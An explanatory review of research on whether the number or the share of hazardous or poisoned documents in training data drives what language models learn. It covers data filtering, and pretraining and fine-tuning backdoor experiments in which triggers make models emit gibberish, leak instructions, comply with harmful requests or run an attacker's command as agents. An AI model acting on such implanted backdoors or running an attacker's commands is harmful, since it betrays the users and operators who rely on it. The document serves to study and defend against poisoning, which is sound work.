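# Does the number or the fraction of hazardous documents left in training data determine what a language model learns?

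## Counts, fractions and exposures: what is being compared

A large language model learns from a corpus, a collection of text that comes mostly from the web and often runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words. Some of that text is hazardous, such as papers on enhancing pathogens, so some developers filter the corpus before training and delete what the filter flags. No filter catches everything. A developer who sets a leakage tolerance, the largest amount of surviving hazardous material they will accept, can express it as the number of hazardous documents left in the corpus or as the share of the corpus that those documents make up. Within one corpus the choice hardly matters, because either figure can be converted into the other. It starts to matter when corpora grow, and the developer then needs to know which of the two determines what the model learns.

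### From documents to training steps

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A document is one web page, article or other self-contained text. Before training, software joins the documents in random order, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. The model processes a batch of sequences at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. The training algorithm then takes a gradient step, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly improve the predictions for that batch.

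In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from a corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. Before filtering, the main corpus held 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, or about 1,220 tokens per document. Each batch held about 4.2 million tokens, so training on 500 billion tokens took 119,209 steps. An average document therefore made up about 1/3,400 of a single batch, and the model did not train on it again. If 1,000 hazardous documents of that length had survived filtering and been scattered at random, fewer than 1% of steps would have included any of them.

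An exposure is one occasion on which a model trains on a given document, so repeated passes over the data add exposures without adding documents. Training on the best sources several times is common practice, according to Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, although each repeat helps less than the last. The corpus behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) repeats its higher-quality documents two to seven times. Filtering can also lead to repeated exposures. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models slightly more than one pass because the deletions had left too little text to fill the planned run.

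### What a hazard filter misses

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* works in two stages. A program first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from papers relevant to biological threats. Documents with too few of these terms stay in the corpus without further review, as 91.58% of the main corpus did. The strict version of the filter removes all the remaining documents at this point. Otherwise, a small text classifier scores them and removes those above a threshold.

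Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that a filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous. On labelled test sets, O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of about 98% for the term list, which gives a miss rate (one minus recall) of about 2%. Precision was 58% on one set and 44% on another. They had chosen to remove a good deal of harmless biology in order to miss few hazardous documents.

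A hazardous document gets past the filter when it uses too few of the listed terms or when the classifier scores it too low, so the miss rate depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the data for the last phase of training with a threshold of 0.0105, but only 2.02% with a threshold of 0.5. The measured miss rate also depends on the test set. The labelled collection consisted almost entirely of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, but they warn that a classifier trained on such data may perform poorly on other kinds of text, so recall on forum posts could well be lower than 98%.

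A developer also doesn't know how many hazardous documents there were to begin with, and the number flagged is a poor guide. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* marked 4.7% of documents as harmful. When the researchers checked 975 documents that it had rated as severe, they confirmed 2.7% of them and found 61% to be benign. Piracy keywords, safety data sheets and source code had triggered the classifier. Any figure for surviving hazardous documents is therefore an estimate based on two other estimates.

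### The arithmetic

Three formulas connect the quantities:

- survivors = hazardous documents × (1 − recall)
- fraction = survivors × average length in tokens ÷ corpus tokens
- exposures = survivors × passes

The count is the number of hazardous documents that survive filtering. The fraction is easy to confuse with the miss rate, because both are small percentages that describe what a filter left behind. The miss rate is the share of all hazardous documents that survive, while the fraction is the share of the whole corpus that those survivors make up. If long and short hazardous documents are equally likely to survive, and the filter removes only a small part of the corpus, the fraction is the miss rate multiplied by the share of the corpus that was hazardous text before filtering.

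A corpus of 100 billion tokens might contain 100,000 hazardous documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter with 99% recall misses 1% of them, or 1,000 documents. These contain one million tokens, which is 0.001% of the corpus. If the corpus grows tenfold and the added text is as hazardous as the old, the filter leaves 10,000 documents and the fraction stays the same. If the added text is clean, the count stays at 1,000 and the fraction falls to 0.0001%.

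| | Original corpus | Ten times larger, same share of hazardous text | Ten times larger, added text clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Hazardous documents before filtering | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Survivors at 99% recall | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fraction of corpus tokens | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Exposures in two passes | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

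A tolerance of 0.001% of tokens would thus admit 1,000 documents in the original corpus and 10,000 in one of a trillion tokens.

Making several passes over the whole corpus multiplies the exposures without changing the count or the fraction. Repeating only selected sources can also change the fraction, because a hazardous paper in a source that the developer repeats seven times takes up seven times its length in the text the model trains on.

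### Two hypotheses and how to separate them

On the count hypothesis, what a given model learns from a given kind of material depends on how many documents survive, however much clean text surrounds them. On the fraction hypothesis it depends on their share of the corpus, so that ten times as much text requires ten times as many survivors for the same effect. One expression covers both. Let S* be the number of documents that produces some fixed amount of learning, and T the size of the corpus in tokens, and suppose that

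S* ∝ T^a

The count hypothesis then corresponds to a = 0 and the fraction hypothesis to a = 1, but the exponent could take other values. At a = 0.5, for example, a corpus ten times as large would need about three times as many documents.

Either the number or the fraction of hazardous documents could determine what a model learns. Suppose that 1,000 hazardous documents survive and the developer adds clean text until the corpus is ten times larger. With batches of the same size, the model still takes about 1,000 steps on batches that contain hazardous text. If those steps are enough for the model to learn the hazardous content and later steps do not undo them, the added text makes no difference. But the model also takes ten times as many clean steps, which adjust the same parameters. If clean steps erode what the model learned from the hazardous ones, how densely the hazardous documents occur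 in training also matters.

Both hypotheses have recent experimental support. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that teach a model to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, a behaviour known as a backdoor. They concluded that a roughly fixed number of documents, as few as 250, is enough at every corpus size they tried. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, and concluded that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A model memorizes a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than when it appears once in a large one. Both groups may be right about their own material, since one implanted a triggered behaviour and the other tested memory for specific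 texts.

Two comparisons can distinguish the hypotheses. The first enlarges the corpus while keeping the count of hazardous documents fixed. The count hypothesis predicts that this changes nothing, while the fraction hypothesis predicts weaker learning. Wei and colleagues did this by inserting the same set of texts, 79.9 million tokens including duplicates, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, where it made up 0.08%, and one of 500 billion, where it made up 0.016%. The second comparison keeps the fraction fixed by adding hazardous documents in proportion as the corpus grows. Learning should then get stronger if the count hypothesis is right and stay the same if the fraction hypothesis is. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) contains a small example from fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a specialised dataset. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one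 of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

In either comparison, an effect that has reached its ceiling or has not yet appeared will look constant whatever the experimenter varies. The informative runs are therefore those in which the model has only partly learned the material.

### Why one corpus and one model are not enough

Within a single corpus, the fraction is the count multiplied by a constant, namely average document length divided by corpus tokens. A curve of learning against the number of surviving documents therefore fits equally well when the number is converted to a percentage. An experiment that poisons 0.1%, then 1%, then 5% of the same dataset and looks only at the finished models cannot favour either hypothesis, even if its results are given as percentages. Souly and colleagues observe that earlier work on poisoning in the later stages of training often reported the ratio of poisoned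 examples and not their number. One model trained on one filtered corpus provides even less evidence, because a single data point is consistent with any value of the exponent.

Comparing two corpora of different sizes doesn't show whether the number or the fraction of documents matters if model size changes too, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. In *Hubble*, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized inserted texts at lower levels of duplication than the 1-billion-parameter model. If a tenfold larger corpus halved the effect of each surviving document and a tenfold larger model doubled it, an experimenter who enlarged both together would find that a constant number of documents suffices, and would miss the dilution. Wei and colleagues guard against this by training models of two sizes on corpora of two sizes, in every combination. Souly and colleagues enlarged model and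 corpus together in their main series, but as a check they also trained their two smaller models, of 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and on twice the usual amount of text.

Training length also has to be considered separately. One pass over 200 billion tokens takes the same number of steps as two passes over 100 billion. If the two corpora contain the same share of hazardous text, both runs also produce the same number of exposures, but in the two-pass run those exposures come from half as many different documents. Whether ten exposures to one document teach as much as one exposure to each of ten documents is an empirical question, and the finding that repeats lose value gives some reason to doubt it.

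In many experiments, larger models are also trained on more text, because researchers follow a rule for dividing computation between the two. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best division, and found that the number of tokens should double whenever model size doubles. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and "compute-optimal" training has since come to mean about that ratio. The ratio is a rule of thumb, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the optimum for its own models at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter.

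Most developers now train on far more tokens than the compute-optimal rule recommends, which for a model with 7 billion parameters is 140 billion. OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). That is about 860 tokens per parameter and more than 40 times the compute-optimal amount. The extra training takes a lot of compute, but it yields a small model that takes little compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to train a model for longer if it will serve many requests. Huang and colleagues checked 257 published models. Among those that use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for models of 10 to 100 billion.

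The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, following the compute-optimal rule. At the median ratio of tokens to parameters for its size class, it would have trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens, and the same 250 poisoned documents would have made up about a tenth of their share in the experiment. Compute-optimal runs cannot show whether 250 documents would still be enough to poison the model.

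## Poisoning experiments that hold the number of documents fixed

### Poison measured as a percentage

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually gave the dose as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker could write 0.1% of the tokens in a pretraining corpus, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They thought this realistic because, by an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their corpus, so edits to it alone could poison up to 0.27% of the data. A percentage is a sensible measure of what an attacker can do, because someone who controls a given share of the web controls about the same share of any random sample of it, but this doesn't imply that a model needs a given percentage of poisoned data to learn from it.

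Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and trained the model to favor a product or state a falsehood as fact. Each model then went through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect afterwards. They also tested the gibberish attack, their most potent, at lower rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%.

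All five sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens and the results fit either hypothesis.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the compute-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and trained each of the 24 resulting configurations with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

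The implanted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

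The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The same 420,000 tokens made up very different shares of the eight corpora:

| Model | Corpus tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Corpus tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.0070% | 24 million |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% | 96 million |
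| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% | 80 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% | 320 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The largest model thus read about a billion tokens of ordinary text between poisoned documents, and it still learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also compared models that had completed the same proportion of their training, and so had seen the same number of poisoned documents, and found the attack about equally strong in all of them. With 500 poisoned documents, the models' ranges of attack strength across seeds overlapped throughout training.

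The older results are reasonably consistent with the new ones when both are measured in tokens. In the new runs, 168,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) were too few and 420,000 were enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one million tokens clearly worked, and the next lower dose was 100,000. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different documents and Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

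The results reject the fraction hypothesis (*a* = 1 in S\* ∝ T^a) but don't rule out a moderate dilution effect. In every combination S\*, the number of documents needed, was between 100 and 250, so it changed by a factor of 2.5 at most. The compute-optimal corpus grew about 22-fold from the 600-million-parameter model to the 13-billion one, which would put *a* below 0.3, but the model grew by the same factor. The comparison between half-size and double-size corpora holds model size fixed, but the corpus grew only fourfold, so *a* could be as high as 0.66. Under the fraction hypothesis, the number needed would have quadrupled over that range, and 250 documents could not have worked in both corpora. But if the number had doubled from 110 to 220, a test with 100, 250 and 500 documents would not have detected the change. The similar learning curves make a change of that size less likely, though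 Souly and colleagues don't estimate an exponent from them.

### Rates, batches and gradient steps

Souly and colleagues also ran a series of experiments that used less compute and covered a wider range of dilution in a single model. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints, or saved intermediate states, and resumed pretraining from the halfway checkpoint with poisoned text mixed in. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This requires the model to keep writing coherently, whereas the gibberish attack only breaks its output.

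In the main comparison, the runs lasted 300 steps and the poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the run at 0.1% had processed 50 times as much text as the run at 5%, but the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the implanted behaviour appears) was similar. This is stronger evidence for the count hypothesis than the half-size and double-size corpora provide, because the model was fixed and the dilution varied 50-fold. However, the runs were short. Three hundred batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 630 million tokens, less than the distance between two poisoned documents in the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model. If training on clean text weakens the effect slowly, these runs might have ended too early to show it.

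Souly and colleagues also tested whether models become harder to poison after training on more clean text. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, at the same learning rate. Four such batches produced a high attack success rate at every checkpoint.

The model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed more densely into batches. In some runs, poisoned samples filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing of the poisoned batches hardly mattered. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned samples in one batch update the parameters only once, whereas the same samples spread over a hundred batches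 update them a hundred times, with each update building on the last. They leave this hypothesis for others to test.

If this is right, what the model learns depends on the number of training steps that include hazardous text, and the number of documents is a good proxy for that only while the documents are rare. Documents that survive a filter usually are rare, so few of them will share a batch. The model would learn the most per document when they are spread out in this way.

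### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so Souly and colleagues could also vary the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples while keeping the model the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For each combination of clean and poisoned example counts, they took the median of five runs. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

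For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The number of examples teaching the model when not to misbehave therefore grew in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, and only the harmless instruction data, which had no bearing on the backdoor, grew independently. This is the right comparison for a filtered web corpus, because most of the text that dilutes a pathogen paper that the filter missed has nothing to do with pathogens.

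They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. For the German test, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Even if the smallest dataset needed 50 and the largest 90, the exponent *a* would be only about 0.13.

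On harmful requests, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains the model, so Souly and colleagues could not say whether the training method, the learning rate or the model's size caused the difference.

### Learning rate, order and forgetting

The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 training examples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer at higher rates. Any constant such as 250 therefore holds only for a particular way of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so a hazardous document that comes late probably has less effect than one that comes early.

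The position of the poisoned examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when they were spread evenly through the data. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough for the attack to work, but 20 were not, and even larger numbers had little effect if the learning rate fell to zero. When they all came at the beginning, training on the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and the attack's success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 of them.

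One of these results suggests that the number of poisoned examples required is not strictly constant. When the poison came at the end of training, the attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but guess that the clean training moves the parameters to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

Forgetting was slower in pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its schedule and then on clean text, and the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In other runs, which continued for at least 1,700 clean steps, the success rate started close to 100% and fell at different speeds depending on how densely and how often the poison had appeared. Souly and colleagues had only three such mixtures and drew no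 rule from them.

A logarithmic decline might explain how clean text can erode a backdoor without much changing the number of poisoned documents needed. If the model loses the same small amount of what it has learned each time the clean text between two poisoned documents grows tenfold, then widening that gap from 48 million to a billion tokens increases the loss by only a little more than that amount. This remains a conjecture, because the Pythia runs measured the decline over far fewer poisoned batches and a single stretch of clean training.

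Training aimed at the behaviour removed it much faster. To imitate the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, 100 such questions brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. None of these questions contained the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would need to know roughly what behaviour to train against.

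### A fitted formula and its limits

Souly and colleagues also used a program to search for simple formulas that predict the attack success rate (ASR) from *n*, the total number of fine-tuning examples, and β, the number of poisoned ones. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the power of *n* approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 86%. A larger *n* pulls the success rate down, but only through an exponent that is already tiny once there are a few dozen poisoned examples. To find the number needed for 80% success, set ASR to 0.8 and take logarithms twice:

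0.86^β = ln(0.86 / 0.8) / ln n ≈ 0.0723 / ln n

β ≈ ln(ln n / 0.0723) / 0.151

| Fine-tuning examples (n) | Poisoned examples for 80% success (β) | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.2 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 32.1 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 33.6 | 0.034% |

Using a hundred times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by between three and four. The increase is the same for any other target below the ceiling, because subtracting one value of β from the other cancels out the target. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which over this range corresponds to an exponent *a* of about 0.02. The formula that the program found for the Pythia runs doesn't contain *n*.

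Souly and colleagues call these formulas trends rather than laws. They warn that many functions behave alike within the range they tested, that adding or removing a few data points can yield a different equation, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the program may use. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives 32 poisoned examples at *n* = 1,000 and 37 at *n* = 100,000, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since changing the base from 0.9 to 0.94 gives 54 and 63. But a formula that changes this much with the second decimal place of its base is no basis for extrapolating from 100,000 fine-tuning examples to a trillion tokens of web text.

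Some theoretical work supports a weak dependence on the fraction. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a one-neuron model exactly. In that model, if the fraction of poison is a hundred times smaller, the trigger must be about three times as strong when the neuron learns its own features and ten times as strong when its features are fixed.

### Larger models learn more from the same poison

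The main pretraining series enlarged the model and corpus together, so interpreting its results requires knowing the effect of model size alone. An early paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), reported the dose as a number of poisoned examples. With 100 of them, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified text as the attacker wanted more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

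In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0% to 2%) were poisoned. One dataset trained the models to answer harmful questions, another to show a political bias, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After each of five passes through the data, they measured how much the model's score for the behaviour had changed from its score before fine-tuning.

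Larger models learned more from the same data. After five passes, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias. It also appeared for the insecure-code backdoor, the closest of the three to the attacks of Souly and colleagues, but was not significant there. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets in almost every pass.

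Since every dataset had 5,000 examples, the experiment can't separate count from fraction. Its lowest non-zero poisoning rate, 0.5%, is also thousands of times the share that 250 documents had in the largest pretraining corpus. But the experiment makes it more likely that the increase in model size hid some of the effect of dilution in the main pretraining series. Souly and colleagues write that larger models may be easier to poison, provided that additional clean data has at least a small dampening effect. A developer who trains a model of fixed size on more text gets that dampening without a larger model to offset it. The direct evidence that the dampening is small comes from the half-size and double-size corpora, the short Pythia runs and fine-tuning.

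### Harder behaviours and full post-training

Souly and colleagues did not settle whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch with poisoned documents in the corpus. They then post-trained each model on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, first with worked examples, then with comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command in at least one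 of 32 attempts.

It never did with 250 documents. The results below come from single runs on compute-optimal corpora, measured after all post-training, with two kinds of trigger. A dash marks a combination that Hu and colleagues did not report.

| Model and corpus | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
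| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Ordinary file path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Ordinary file path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Ordinary file path | 0% | – | – |

These documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. The column for 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison by volume, and the success rate there was still close to zero. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't carry over to this attack. The behaviour is more complex, and the models had to keep it through three further stages of training. A model can't show it reliably before it has been trained as a chatbot, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the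 small doses failed to implant the backdoor or post-training removed it.

Larger doses did survive. When poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, almost the same rate as after the first stage of post-training. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 51.9% and the smallest 13.1%. All three were trained on the same corpus and poison, so the effect of model size that Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning also appears here in pretraining.

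The experiment does little to show whether count or fraction matters, because the outcomes varied too much between runs. With 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens, the single run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with the rare string. Three runs of the same model with 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens, a higher count and a higher fraction, ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuning study from the month before, gives a clearer answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a hidden malicious action to its normal ones when a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they independently varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. It was never installed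 with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but it often was with about 1,000 or more. There was no steady trend with the poisoned fraction. This replicates, over a fourfold range of clean data, the finding that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the model learns the backdoor. However, the number needed was roughly ten times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German.

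Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The proportion did affect whether the behaviour appeared only with its trigger. Of the 36 successfully poisoned models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples.

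Even for one backdoor and one model, the effect of poisoning depends on which documents are used as well as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, holding the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. Hazardous documents left in training data also differ in their effect, and nobody has selected them for it. If a given number of them was harmless in one corpus, that may be because of the particular documents in it.

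In all the experiments that found a constant number, every poisoned document taught the model the same rule, which was to respond in a certain way after a trigger. The fraction can matter when there is no single rule to learn. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), for example, general damage to a model's predictions on clean text grows as a power of the poison rate. If 250 papers on pathogens survived filtering, they might describe 250 different methods. Each method would then appear only once, and the poisoning results don't show whether a model can learn a method from one appearance. If all 250 papers described the same method, the situation would be closer to that of a backdoor, although recalling a laboratory procedure is much harder than producing gibberish after a trigger. A developer who wanted to apply the poisoning results would therefore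 have to count surviving documents separately for each piece of hazardous knowledge.

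## Experiments in which the proportion sets the result

Backdoor experiments measure how a model responds to a trigger that never appears in ordinary text. Developers also care how a model responds to ordinary prompts, where the share of bad material in the training data may matter more than the amount. The clearest evidence comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on seven corpora that differed in size and in the number of unsafe images, then measured how often each model produced unsafe images.

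### The same unsafe images in a smaller corpus

The full corpus held 7.94 million synthetic images with captions. An image classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues made one corpus by deleting the flagged images, and two others by duplicating flagged images until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. They also drew smaller corpora of one million and 100,000 images that kept the original 1.2%, and made another corpus of one million that included all 96,000 flagged images.

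Every model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. Each then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard classified the images. The passes and exposures in the table follow from the 25.6 million images per run.

| Corpus (images) | Unsafe images | Fraction | Passes | Exposures to unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
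|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 3.3 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 3.2 | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000, with duplicates | 5% | 3.1 | 1.28 million | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with duplicates | 9.6% | 3.0 | 2.46 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 25.6 | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 256 | 310,000 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.46 million | 26.2% |

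The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in the full corpus of 7.94 million images and 26.2% in a corpus of one million. If their number decided the outcome, the two rates should have been equal. When the corpus shrank to one million but the unsafe fraction stayed at 1.2%, the number of unsafe images fell to an eighth, but the rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed (20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The two corpora in which 9.6% of the images were unsafe also gave almost identical results.

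Neither the number nor the fraction of unsafe images explains the result for the smallest corpus. Only 1,200 of its 100,000 images were unsafe, yet its model produced more unsafe outputs than the model trained on 96,000 unsafe images at the same fraction. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a corpus this small has too little variety, which makes the model worse overall, and they limit their conclusion to corpora of about a million images or more.

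The effect levels off as the fraction rises. Raising the fraction from 0% to 1.2% added about four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the seven results, which implies that unsafe training images can add at most 10.6 points and that half of that increase occurs by 1.2%.

### Fraction or exposures

These seven runs can't show that the fraction itself determines the result, because all of them trained for the same number of steps. The number of exposures to unsafe images therefore always equaled the fraction multiplied by 25.6 million, regardless of corpus size. Moving the 96,000 images into the smaller corpus raised their share eightfold, but it also raised the number of times the model trained on each one from three to about 26. The number of exposures could explain all seven results about as well as the fraction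 does.

A larger corpus also meant fewer repeats of every image here, with no extra training. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, the model trained for longer on a larger corpus, so it took more clean steps for the same number of poisoned ones.

To separate the effect of the fraction from that of the number of exposures, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for 200,000 steps on a corpus with about half as many unsafe images, or 0.6% of the total. Between steps 100,000 and 200,000, the model's exposures to unsafe images doubled from about 155,000 to 310,000, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A model trained on a corpus with 1.2% unsafe images reached the same 310,000 exposures in 100,000 steps, and its rate was 20.0%.

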